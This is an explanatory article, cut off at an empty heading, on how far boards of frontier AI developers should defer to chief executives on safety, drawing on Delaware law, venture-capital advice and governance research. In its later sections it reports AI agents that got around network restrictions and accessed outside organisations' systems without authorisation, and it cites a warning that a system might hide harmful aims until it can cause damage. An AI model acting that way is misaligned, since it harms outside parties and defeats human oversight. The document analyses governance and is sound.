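# Independence of boards from chief executives at AI developers on safety

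## Boards, chief executives and three positions on safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A chief executive runs the company, and a board of directors oversees and can usually dismiss the chief executive. Board independence on safety becomes an issue when the chief executive thinks a model is safe enough to release or to go on training, but some directors doubt it. The directors then have to decide how far to rely on the chief executive's judgment and how far on their own. The decision matters more than in most industries because many researchers think that advanced AI carries catastrophic risk, the chance of harm to very many people outside the company, far beyond what the company could ever pay for.

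In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned to the post within five days.

### What directors and chief executives do

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board either manages the company itself or directs the people who do. Nearly all boards of any size direct others. Most directors work part-time and have other jobs, while the chief executive works at the company every day, hires the senior staff, divides up the budget and decides which products to build and when to sell them. The board, not the shareholders, has authority over the business, according to Open Casebook, a free law textbook. A few major transactions also need the shareholders'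 consent, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, but the board generally makes the other business decisions.

The chief executive is an officer of the company, and in law holds the post until a successor takes over, or until resignation or removal. Choosing the chief executive is one of the board's main tasks. The others, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose principles of corporate governance many governments use as a benchmark, are guiding strategy, overseeing how the company manages risk, policing conflicts of interest, monitoring the performance of the top executives and replacing them when necessary. The OECD also expects a board to specify the types and degree of risk that the company will accept. At a frontier AI developer, this is a safety decision, though a very general one.

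Directors have no power individually and must act as a board, by voting. By default, a majority of the board must be present for a vote to count, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a motion. Directors can also act without meeting, but only if they all agree in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board, as most do, can therefore block a written decision but can be outvoted at a meeting.

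Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any of them, with or without cause. The main exception is a board on which only a third or a half of the seats come up for election each year. Shareholders can remove members of such a board only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who is also a director, but only shareholders can remove that person from the board.

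The chair leads the board and usually decides when and where it meets, which is important when the board needs to discuss the chief executive. Some companies have one person serve as both chair and chief executive. The OECD regards separating the two roles as good practice. As an alternative, it accepts a "lead director" who is independent of management and has enough authority to run the board when management has a conflict of interest.

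A committee is a group of directors, or in Delaware sometimes a single director, to whom the board delegates part of its work. The board can give a committee nearly all of its powers, but a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that legally require a shareholder vote. The most important committee for this subject is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. A purely advisory committee has much less power, and outsiders cannot tell from a committee's name which kind it is.

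An independent director here means a board member with no job, money or close tie that would make it hard to oppose the chief executive. This is stricter than everyday usage. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but its basic test is whether a director has a "material relationship" with the company, and the board decides whether one exists. A director could pass that test and still be an old friend of the chief executive. Companies that call their directors independent generally mean something closer to the exchange's definition.

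### Four forms of company

Directors' freedom to act depends on who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders can replace the directors, who must serve shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, directors of such a corporation may consider customers, staff and the public, but the ultimate purpose of their decisions is value for stockholders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

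A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The form dates only from 2013, and a Delaware court first ruled on its directors' duties in July 2026. PBC status does not by itself change who elects the directors, since a PBC otherwise follows the same rules as any Delaware corporation.

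A company overseen by a nonprofit is controlled by a body without shareholders, so its investors may have put in billions and still have no vote on who governs it. This was the case at OpenAI in 2023, when the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", according to a New York University specialist quoted in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Since October 2025 OpenAI has combined nonprofit oversight with a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees OpenAI Group, a PBC that builds and sells the models. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions when they let the change go ahead. In the view of the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026),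 the most important condition requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. An ordinary PBC board must balance the two.

The fourth form is the company controlled by its founder. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose the directors and is often the founder and chief executive. This control usually comes from a second class of shares with extra votes. SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired the AI developer xAI, is the extreme example. Under its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, each Class B share has ten votes and the holders of that class elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk, the founder, chief executive and chairman, held 85.1% of the votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported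 that only a vote of the Class B shares, which he controls, can remove him from any of his posts. This is unusual even among founder-led companies. Governance experts in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* said that boards normally keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, however many votes the founder has.

Formal authority may have little effect if the founder can replace the directors who use it. Under the OECD's principles, directors in a controlled company still owe their duty to the company and all its shareholders, including small ones, but this duty does not give them the votes to prevent their removal.

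### What "safety" means in a boardroom

Most safety work never reaches a board. Engineers fix a fault or a manager delays a feature without any director hearing of it. The safety matters that do reach directors tend to concern one of four things.

The most familiar case is the release of a model. A launch has a date, a product and usually a set of test results, so a board has something definite to approve or refuse. At OpenAI, the Foundation has the power on paper to halt a release, as part of its approval rights over safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the restructuring.

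Training is harder for a board to oversee. A run can go on for months, and nobody has to ask the directors' permission on any particular day. Yet some of the gravest concerns arise before customers see the model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, thinks that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he describes a meaningful risk that this leads to an irreversible loss of human control "in the very near term". He is extremely uncertain about when research might become fully automatic, and says it could take several months or several years. If he is right, a board that reviews models only when they are ready to ship reviews them too late. OpenAI has moved some outside scrutiny to the earlier stage.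 The blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, and that the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use.

After an incident, a company has to decide what to stop, whom to tell and how much ordinary work to give up while it makes repairs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems after a security incident that involved an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

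The last matter is whether directors can believe what management tells them, and the other three depend on it. Directors who do not work at the company see far less than its managers, and most of what they know about a model's test results comes from people who report to the chief executive. Delaware law protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith, which is reasonable because no board could function otherwise, but a director is still badly placed if the reports are wrong. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, has said that the board was in this position. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she told an interviewer the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright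 lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying that directors "couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". This is the testimony of one party to a bitter dispute, but it illustrates the problem that a board that distrusts its main source of information cannot judge a release, a training run or an incident on the merits.

### Three positions, and a release planned for Friday

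Directors who face a safety question can take one of three positions towards the chief executive. An invented company illustrates how they differ.

The company has seven directors, including the chief executive. On Monday he tells the others that a new model will ship on Friday. The head of safety asks for six more weeks because her team has not finished testing whether the model's safeguards withstand determined misuse. The chief executive replies that the tests so far have found nothing serious, that a rival will launch something similar within the month, and that safety teams always want more time. He may be right on all three points, and her worry may still be justified.

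Backing means advising the chief executive but leaving decisions to him for as long as he holds the job. A director who takes this view will ask what the unfinished tests might find, and she may say that she would wait in his place. If he still wants to ship the model on Friday, it ships on Friday. She has decent reasons for deferring to him. He knows the product and the staff much better than she does, and when one person decides, everyone knows who is responsible for the result. If the board reopens this launch, it can also expect whoever loses the company's internal argument over the next one to appeal to the board.

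Correcting first means keeping the chief executive in place under stated conditions and a deadline, with help to meet them. Here the director treats Friday as a symptom of the company setting a launch date without deciding which tests must come before it. She wants the chief executive to agree to a list of tests that every model must pass, and she offers money for outside testers to shorten the six weeks. She also proposes that the board check in three months whether the new procedure works. This position does not guarantee her a delay. If he accepts the conditions for future models but insists on shipping this one, she has four days to decide whether to let it ship or look for votes, and either choice moves her to one of the other two positions. Correction takes weeks or months, which is too long for some safety decisions.

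Acting independently means using the board's powers against the chief executive's wishes, which can range from blocking a release to dismissing him. A director who takes this position asks the chair to call a meeting before Friday. She wants to hear from the head of safety, and perhaps an outside expert, without the chief executive in the room. If she is persuaded, she proposes a motion to hold the model back. With all seven directors present, she needs three colleagues to vote with her. If the motion passes, the chief executive keeps his job but is given an instruction he dislikes. Dismissal is the most extreme form of this position, and a director can favour a delay without wanting to dismiss him.

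A director who acts independently doesn't have to side with the head of safety. She might listen to both the head of safety and the chief executive, conclude that the remaining tests are unlikely to change anything, and vote to ship. The model could ship on the same day with a director who backs the chief executive, but that director would have left the judgment about risk to the chief executive instead of making it herself and being ready to act on it.

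All three positions would be harder to hold if the chief executive had told the board on Monday that the tests were complete, and a director learned on Wednesday that they were not. The director who backs him would have been giving advice based on a false report. The director who prefers correction could still set conditions, but she would need someone other than the chief executive to tell her whether he had met them. The director who acts independently would have to consider whether he made a mistake or meant to mislead the board, as well as what to do about the launch.

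## The startup rule of backing the chief executive or replacing them

In the invented company, the director who backs the chief executive lets the model ship on Friday even though she would have waited. She is following a rule that venture capitalists teach startup directors, which is to back the chief executive or replace them. A venture capital firm buys part of a startup, usually takes a seat on its board, and profits if the startup is later sold or goes public. Much of the everyday advice on how directors should treat chief executives comes from partners at these firms, because they may sit on dozens of boards over a career and few other people get that much practice.

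*The three roles of private company boards* (The American CEO, 2014) states the rule in one sentence: "I support the CEO until they are not the CEO." Under this maxim, a director who has doubts about the chief executive does nothing to weaken his authority. If she concludes that he has to go, she must tell the other directors and tell him to his face. If the rest of the board disagrees, she should probably resign. The chief executive recommends strategy, acquisitions and the annual budget, and the board ratifies or refuses each recommendation. If it refuses, it waits for him to bring a new proposal rather than writing its own.

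Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, takes an even narrower view of the board's job. He thinks a board's fundamental responsibility is to hire, fire and pay the chief executive, according to a 2021 essay that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, wrote for Greylock, the venture capital firm where he was a partner. Taken literally, this means that directors who dislike a company's strategy can either replace the chief executive or accept the strategy. Hoffman agrees only in part. He considers choosing the chief executive one of several fundamental responsibilities, and he also expects management to bring large financial commitments to the board before making them.

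Hoffman's views are of particular interest because he sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. He left before the board dismissed Altman that November.

### Green, yellow and red

In an interview with Elad Gil in *Board and CEO transitions and other governance issues*, Hoffman compares a board's attitude toward its chief executive to a traffic light.

At green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. Hoffman wants directors to bring something useful to every meeting, but to phrase it as a question. A director might describe a risk she sees in the strategy, suggest a way to measure it, and ask what the management team thinks. If the team has already considered the point and disagrees, the matter ends there. The exception is very big decisions, such as selling the company, buying another one or staking all its capital on a single project. The chief executive has to discuss those with the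 board first, and if the directors dislike what they hear, the light may no longer be green.

Yellow means that the directors doubt whether they should be at green. Hoffman says they must agree, as a board, that they are at yellow, and must also agree on how and by when they will leave it. If a startup has missed its sales targets for three quarters, for example, its board might give the chief executive until June to hire a head of sales and sign two large customers. If he does both, the board goes back to green. Otherwise, it starts to look for a successor. Hoffman finds that inexperienced directors skip this step and leave the chief executive under suspicion indefinitely. He thinks this is the worst place to be, because a chief executive whose board only half-trusts him can't act with confidence, so the company is stuck too.

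Red means the board knows it needs a new chief executive. The current one may not know this yet, and may stay in the job for months. Hoffman prefers that the board and the chief executive plan the succession together, but he accepts that it can also happen in a day, with the board introducing the successor to the outgoing chief executive.

Green corresponds to backing. Yellow resembles correcting first, though Hoffman developed it for doubts about how well someone runs a business, not about safety. Red means dismissal, which is only one form of acting independently. The lights rate the person rather than the decision, so they have no setting for a board that trusts its chief executive but thinks one decision is wrong. The closest fit is the exception for very big decisions, but Hoffman's examples all concern the company's ownership or money, and he does not discuss whether launching a dangerous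 product would count.

In practice, startup boards may have few options between advising a chief executive and dismissing them. A venture investor argues in Reaction Wheel's *Your Board of Directors is Probably Going to Fire You* (2021) that a board's one powerful tool is firing the chief executive. A company's bylaws may require the board to approve the budget, but if a founder ignored that rule, the directors would replace the founder rather than sue. If this is right, directors trained on startup boards will have had little practice at saying no to a chief executive they intend to keep.

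### A less deferential rule than it sounds

Hoffman explicitly rejects reading the maxim as an instruction to do whatever the founder wants. In the Greylock essay, he criticises investors who advertise themselves as friendly to entrepreneurs but turn out to be passive. He wants directors to tell the chief executive about big risks and to ask uncomfortable questions. He also thinks directors need relationships with other people in the company to judge how well the chief executive is doing. In his view, a director who says she would never replace a chief executive is failing in her legal duty to the company.

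Fred Wilson, another venture capitalist, goes further in AVC's *The Board Of Directors* (2012). He agrees that a board should not run the company and that directors who meddle do harm, but he thinks a good board manages itself and does not let the chief executive manage it. He adds that neither the founder, the chief executive nor the largest shareholder should control the board, and admits that this view is controversial among technology companies.

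How far a board should defer to the chief executive depends on the age of the company. When a startup has raised only its first money from investors, Hoffman says, replacing the chief executive is "almost never an option". Directors who want to replace them should consider selling the company or shutting it down, since they have almost certainly made a bad investment. At this stage the company will probably fail whatever the board does, and it has little of value to protect except its founders.

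Hoffman divides a company's growth into five stages by number of employees, from a "family" of fewer than ten to a "nation" of 10,000 or more. By the fourth stage, which starts at 1,000 employees, he expects the board to weigh protecting what the company has built against making new bets, and he accepts that the founder may no longer have the right skills. He writes that no one can know whether someone who leads a handful of people will be able to lead 10,000. The largest frontier developers have thousands of employees, so by his own reasoning, his advice never to replace an early founder does not apply to them.

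### Why directors defer

The best argument for the rule is that the chief executive knows more about the company than the directors do. Hoffman estimates that founders and their staff work 80 to 100 hours a week on the company, while an ordinary director spends one or two. A director may have more general experience, but the founder learns faster about the company's product and customers, and a director who judges him by last year's mistakes will overlook what he has learned since.

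Hoffman's evidence is mostly his own history. At SocialNet, his first startup, he began with a poor plan for attracting users. He realised this and was moving to online marketing when two or so experienced directors decided he was out of his depth and told him to advertise on television, which he thought was disastrous advice. Later, at LinkedIn, a director insisted that the company's business would be advertising and that everything else was a waste of time. LinkedIn made its money mainly from subscriptions and software, and Hoffman had to spend hours defending a strategy that turned out to be correct. These are a founder's memories of arguments he believes he won, and he does not tell the stories of founders whose directors were right. They still illustrate how a part-time director can do damage without winning a vote, by using up the chief executive's time.

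There is also a theoretical argument for leaving founders in control, which *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) summarises from several decades of economic research. A founder who expects investors to overrule him has less reason to put years of work into the company or to learn things that only he could learn. He also has knowledge that he can't fully explain to anyone else, so some of it goes unused when others decide. This second point holds only if the founder and the investors want roughly the same thing. If they don't, his superior knowledge makes it easier for him to pursue his own aims at their expense.

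The other main argument is that replacements often disappoint. Hoffman estimates that even when a careful and competent board chooses a new chief executive, the chance that the company improves is one in two at best. He bases this on experience and gives no data. He says boards usually hire for skills, but a startup needs someone with a founder's commitment and enough moral authority to take unpopular risks. He told Gil that boards should treat the search as one for a co-founder who joins late. An outside manager without that attitude will, at best, keep the company on its existing course.

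Forcing out a founder also causes problems. According to the investor at Reaction Wheel, the founder usually hired most of the team and often holds the most important customer relationships. The successor tends to bring in trusted colleagues, so many existing managers leave as well, and the company has to issue new shares to attract their replacements. The investor says the outcome is usually quite bad when a board fires a founder, and often good when the founder helps find a successor. He concedes that this probably reflects some selection bias, because boards tend to fire people when the company is already in trouble.

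A small company may not find a good replacement. *The American CEO* points out that boards mostly want a change when the company is doing badly and money is short, and no proven chief executive would take the job then. This hardly applies to a frontier developer, which can offer an outsider enormous resources and one of the most prominent jobs in business. The loss of staff and confidence is a more serious worry there, because researchers loyal to the founder can easily find work with a competitor.

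### The friendly-boards model

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) use a mathematical model to show that shareholders can be better off with a board that is less independent of the chief executive, which is an argument for the rule.

In the model, a board has two jobs: advising the chief executive and monitoring him, which includes stopping him when he pursues his own interests. Both jobs require information that only he has. If he shares it, he gets better advice, but the directors can also monitor him more closely. A more independent board monitors harder, and at some point he decides that the advice is not worth the closer monitoring and stops telling the directors anything he doesn't have to, so the board does both jobs badly.

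In a simplified version with invented numbers, good advice is worth 4 to the chief executive, and he loses 10 whenever the board overrules him. If he shares what he knows, he gets the advice, but the directors overrule him with probability *p*. If he keeps quiet, he gets no advice, and the directors know too little to overrule him. Sharing brings him 4 − 10*p* on average, so he gains from it only if *p* is below 0.4. He would therefore share everything with a fairly mild board that would overrule him three times in ten, but nothing with a strict one that would do so six times in ten, which means the strict board never overrules him.

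Shareholders do better with the mild board in this example, but the mildest possible board would not be best for them. Directors who never overruled the chief executive would hear about everything but would not prevent any bad decisions. The best board for shareholders is as strict as it can be while the chief executive still confides in it. The model is therefore a reason to avoid the most independent boards, but not to appoint directors who do as they are told.

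The result also depends on the chief executive being the board's only source of information. If directors receive test results or staff warnings by another route, the chief executive loses much of the power to punish a strict board by withholding information, and the case for a friendly board is weaker. Friendliness does not help if the chief executive gives the directors false information.

Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, later checked part of the theory by surveying all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of companies listed in Sweden in 2005, of whom 628 replied. Directors who said that the chief executive often asked for their advice also felt better informed by management and more active in discussions. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt that they participated less. Directors who were friends with the chief executive tended to see their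 role as advisory. These results fit the model, but the survey measured how well informed directors felt, which may differ from how well informed they were. The chief executive's friends might feel well informed because they are or because they trust him, and directors can't notice that they are missing information they have never heard of.

Adams also cites two studies that looked at results rather than opinions. Schmidt (2008) found that, among companies that needed a lot of advice, those whose directors had social ties to the chief executive earned more from takeovers. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2009) found that performance worsened when companies in businesses that are hard for outsiders to understand added outside directors. Few businesses are harder for outsiders to understand than training frontier models, so the second finding is a warning against filling an AI developer's board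 with independent outsiders. Both studies measured financial performance, though, not accidents or harm to the public.

Investors' advice to founders suggests that a friendly board may be less well informed than the model implies. Reaction Wheel tells founders to speak to each director separately before every meeting, learn in advance how each will vote, and be present when directors get together outside the boardroom. The aim is to keep directors from discussing the chief executive in his absence. It also tells founders not to make directors think during a board meeting. The same investor insists that founders pass on bad news quickly and listen to criticism, so their directors would hear about most problems. But the directors would hear from one person, who would already have a solution to propose, and they would have few chances to discuss the problems with each other.

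### How often boards replace founders

Figures on how long founders keep their jobs suggest that startup directors do not simply defer to them. Noam Wasserman (2011), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, an article first published in 2008, analysed 212 American startups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year 40% still held the post, and fewer than a quarter led their company's initial public offering.

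These numbers include founders who left willingly. In *When Founders are Replaced*, a talk at Stanford, Wasserman (2012) said that boards had initiated 73% of the changes. His other figures were slightly different this time, with half of founders replaced after a little more than four years, and he did not give a sample size. Together, these two figures mean that boards pushed out more than a third of founders within about four years. He also found that founders are more likely to be replaced after successes such as finishing the product or raising a new round of money, because the company then needs different skills and, after a new round, has more investors on its board. A founder who has just succeeded is also the least likely to accept that he should go.

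These figures are hard to square with Hoffman's claim that replacing an early-stage chief executive is almost never an option. Stage explains some of the difference, since Hoffman means companies that have raised one or two rounds and Wasserman's count extends well beyond that. Even so, half of the founders in the 212 startups were gone within three years. Hoffman was giving advice rather than describing what boards do, and many boards evidently did otherwise.

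The figures are also old, and founders have since gained more control of their boards. Ewens and Malenko found that venture capitalists held a majority of seats after the second round of financing in 60% of the startups that first raised money in 2003, but in only about 25% of those that first raised it in 2013. Over the same period, the share of boards with a founder majority almost doubled. Boards may well replace fewer founders today than they did in Wasserman's data, although a count of board seats can't confirm this.

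The evidence on whether replacement helps the company goes partly against the rule. Wasserman reported in the 2008 article that founders who gave up more equity built more valuable companies, and that more often than not the higher returns came after a professional chief executive had taken over. Wasserman's much larger 2016 study of 6,130 American startups, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, found that companies were significantly less valuable when the founder still controlled the board, the chief executive's post or both.

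This does not prove that replacing founders makes companies more valuable. A startup with a promising product needs a lot of money to grow, and investors ask for board seats and influence in return. The founders of the most valuable companies would then have the least control, even if replacing founders had added no value. Wasserman gives a similar explanation, arguing that founders must choose between control and value because startups need outside resources. His results still make it harder to argue that outside chief executives usually fail.

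### Independent directors on startup boards

No law requires private startups to have independent directors, but about half do. Ewens and Malenko compiled the membership of 7,780 American startup boards between 2002 and 2017, using securities filings, a commercial database and their own research into individual directors. They counted a director as independent if the director was not a founder or employee and had no affiliation with an investor.

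The average board over a startup's life has between four and five members. About two are venture capitalists, fewer than two are founders or other executives, and slightly less than one is an independent director. Control changes hands as the company raises money.

| Round of financing | Most common arrangement | Share of startups |
|---|---|---|
| First | Founders and executives hold a majority | 47% |
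| Second | No side has a majority, so independent directors break ties | 36% |
| Fourth | Venture capitalists hold a majority | 62% |

At the middle stage, after the second financing round, the typical board has two executives, two venture capitalists and one independent director. If the executives and the investors disagree about whether to sell the company or replace its chief executive, the independent director decides. Ewens and Malenko call this role mediation. Because neither side can impose its interests on the other, founders are more willing to commit their work and investors to commit their money.

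Two further findings suggest that boards bring in a neutral person when they expect conflict. An independent director was 19% more likely to hold the deciding vote when the first round included a venture capital firm with a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely to hold it when the investors had already backed the same founder or chief executive in an earlier company. After investors have taken control, new independent directors tend to have experience as executives and on the boards of listed companies, and their job is closer to advising.

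The pattern also reflects the relative bargaining power of founders and investors. Cloud computing made it much cheaper to start certain kinds of company after 2006, and in those industries venture capitalists became less likely to control the board. Founders also kept more control in regions where investors had more money to spend. A board's make-up is therefore partly negotiated, and a founder whom many investors want to fund can keep control whether or not this makes for good oversight.

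Practitioners disagree about how neutral the mediators are. Reaction Wheel warns founders that independent directors tend to side with investors, who often proposed them and can offer them more business in future. Ewens and Malenko found that independent directors who join early are less likely than later ones to have past connections to either side, and have often been founders themselves, which might make them more sympathetic to the chief executive. In both accounts, independence on a startup board means standing between the founder and the investors. Both own shares and gain if the company becomes more valuable, so the disputes that reach the independent director are about who runs the company and when to sell it. Neither side represents people outside the company who might be harmed by its products.

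## Where the startup rule fails for products that can cause catastrophes

The startup rule that a board should back the chief executive or replace them suits companies that begin from "default mortality", as Hoffman put it to Gil. Their founders have to gamble nearly everything to build something that lasts, and directors who slow them down make failure more likely.

The startup rule makes sense when the worst outcome is losing the investment, the people who bear the loss agreed to it, results soon show whether the chief executive was right, the company can reverse a bad decision, and the company has little to lose. None of these conditions holds reliably at a frontier developer.

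### The five assumptions

An investor who puts $5 million into a startup can lose at most $5 million. The possible losses from advanced AI have no such limit. Christiano expects that if companies build superintelligent systems without much better methods of keeping them aligned with human intentions, people will permanently lose control of those systems, and most people could die. Nobody has built such systems yet, but smaller accidents have already affected outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

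The people a catastrophe would harm have also not consented to the risk. In a startup, Hoffman says, everyone has "bought into the same game". The investors chose the risk, and the staff could have worked elsewhere. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Those organisations had not agreed to take any such risk. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, describes the developers' incentives as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

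Startup directors can expect to find out fairly soon whether they backed the right person, because sales figures arrive every quarter. Rare accidents give much less feedback. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases would still pass without one about 90% of the time, compared with about 98% if the chance were 0.2%. A director who has watched ten launches go well therefore has little idea which risk she has been accepting.

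She can learn more from near misses, if they are common enough and someone recognises them. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a system with harmful aims might behave well until it could do serious damage, which might leave few near misses. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

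A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that it has published for anyone to download, and withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand. A board that either backs or replaces its chief executive lets him decide, then removes him if he decides badly. Removing him protects the company from his next mistake but does not undo a catastrophe he has already caused.

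### How far Hoffman meets the objection

The assumption that the company has little to lose is the easiest to reject, and Hoffman rejects it himself. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Hoffman expects boards to guard more against losses as a company grows. He told Gil that by the time a company is listed on a stock exchange, its investors think its main responsibility is to preserve the value of its assets.

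A board that followed this advice would be much more careful than the board of a small startup. But the assets Hoffman mentions are a team, a market position and a profitable business, all of which belong to the company. Directors could protect them well and still ignore the risk of a far larger loss to everyone else.

Hoffman has also written about harm to outsiders. In *Responsible Blitzscaling*, Hoffman and Yeh (2018) discuss the duties of companies that put speed ahead of efficiency in order to grow. They believe a company's responsibilities go beyond obeying the law and maximising shareholder value. They distinguish local risks from systemic ones, such as nuclear war, which could destroy an entire system. In Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* (2019), Hoffman says of risks that would break one of society's systems, "You should not take those risks."

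This exception covers the worst AI accidents, but Hoffman and Yeh address it to the people who run the company and give directors no part in applying it. The chief executive would have to decide whether his own product posed a systemic risk while worrying that a competitor might overtake him if he paused, a danger Hoffman and Yeh warn of in the same chapter. The category of systemic risk is also vague. Their examples include a guest wrecking an Airbnb host's home, which they count as systemic because it threatened hosts' trust in the company. Hoffman is also fairly optimistic about AI. In December 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported his warning against overthinking its risks. A director could accept the exception but disagree with him about which models it covers.

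### An illustrative release

A board's decision to release a model can depend heavily on whose losses it counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would gain $10bn by releasing a model now. An accident would destroy the company, which is worth $500bn, and cost outsiders another $5,000bn.

If the directors count only the company's losses, the release pays as long as the chance of an accident multiplied by $500bn is less than $10bn, so the chance must be below 2%. If they count everyone's losses, they multiply by $5,500bn instead, and the chance must be below about 0.18%.

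| Chance of an accident | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to everyone | Director loyal to shareholders | Director loyal to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5bn | $5.5bn | Approves | Approves |
| 1% | $5bn | $55bn | Approves | Refuses |
| 3% | $15bn | $165bn | Refuses | Refuses |

Between 0.18% and 2%, the two directors vote differently even if they agree on every fact and both trust the chief executive. *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest* (Schwarcz, 2016) made the same point about large banks after the financial crisis. A risky venture can be worthwhile for a bank's investors but not for the public, so making managers more loyal to investors does not solve the problem.

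The gap widens as the possible accident gets worse. If the harm to outsiders were ten times as large, the public's threshold would fall to about 0.02%, but the company's would stay at 2% because it can't lose more than everything it has. Weil observes that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has "no further reason to care" about causing more harm. Expecting a government rescue would widen the gap further. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse. If the company expected a rescue to save half its value, its threshold would rise to 4%.

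Other considerations narrow the gap. The example leaves out what outsiders gain from the model. If customers and others gained $40bn beyond what they paid, the public's threshold would rise to about 0.9%, and a gain of $100bn would raise it to the company's 2%. Many shareholders also own other companies that an accident would damage. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) points out that the failure of a systemically important bank causes losses throughout a diversified portfolio. If the AI company's shareholders bore a tenth of the outside losses, their threshold would fall to 1%. A founder with most of his wealth in the company would not have this reason for caution.

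### Competition between developers

Chief executives can reply that if a cautious developer holds back, a careless one will take its place. Hoffman and Yeh made a general version of this argument about fast-growing technology companies in *Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh defend their book Blitzscaling*, where they wrote that someone will build an Amazon and "the only question is who and how". Fried and Reiter, who are at Harvard, apply the argument to AI. They expect that if only one or two companies have directors who can put safety ahead of profit, other companies will rush to take the opportunities those companies give up.

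The chief executives say they feel this pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and Altman agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

Competition from a careless rival can justify releasing a risky model only if the release keeps the rival's model off the market. Suppose the company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 1.5% chance. Launching first lowers the total risk from 1.5% to 1% if it keeps the rival's model off the market, but raises it to about 2.5% if the rival launches anyway. A launch may instead push rivals to hurry.

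Research on other industries doesn't settle how much competition reduces companies' care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews work on accidents that harm people who are not customers. In the simplest models, competition does not make companies less careful as long as they have to pay for the harm. It can make them less careful when safety research is expensive and rivals benefit from it for free, or when other investments pay better. These conditions seem likely at AI developers, but the evidence from pollution is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

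The same review describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company may take more care than society needs if it mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident, but takes too little if it mainly fears poor profits. Frontier developers have reason to worry about profits. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

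Competition is therefore a serious argument for some releases, but a weak one for deferring to the chief executive. Directors can weigh a rival's likely response as well as the chief executive can, and they can distinguish a delay of six weeks from a pause of years. A chief executive can make the same argument about nearly every launch, so a board that always accepts it will almost never refuse one. Christiano thinks international coordination is necessary to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down when necessary.

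### Probabilities and expertise

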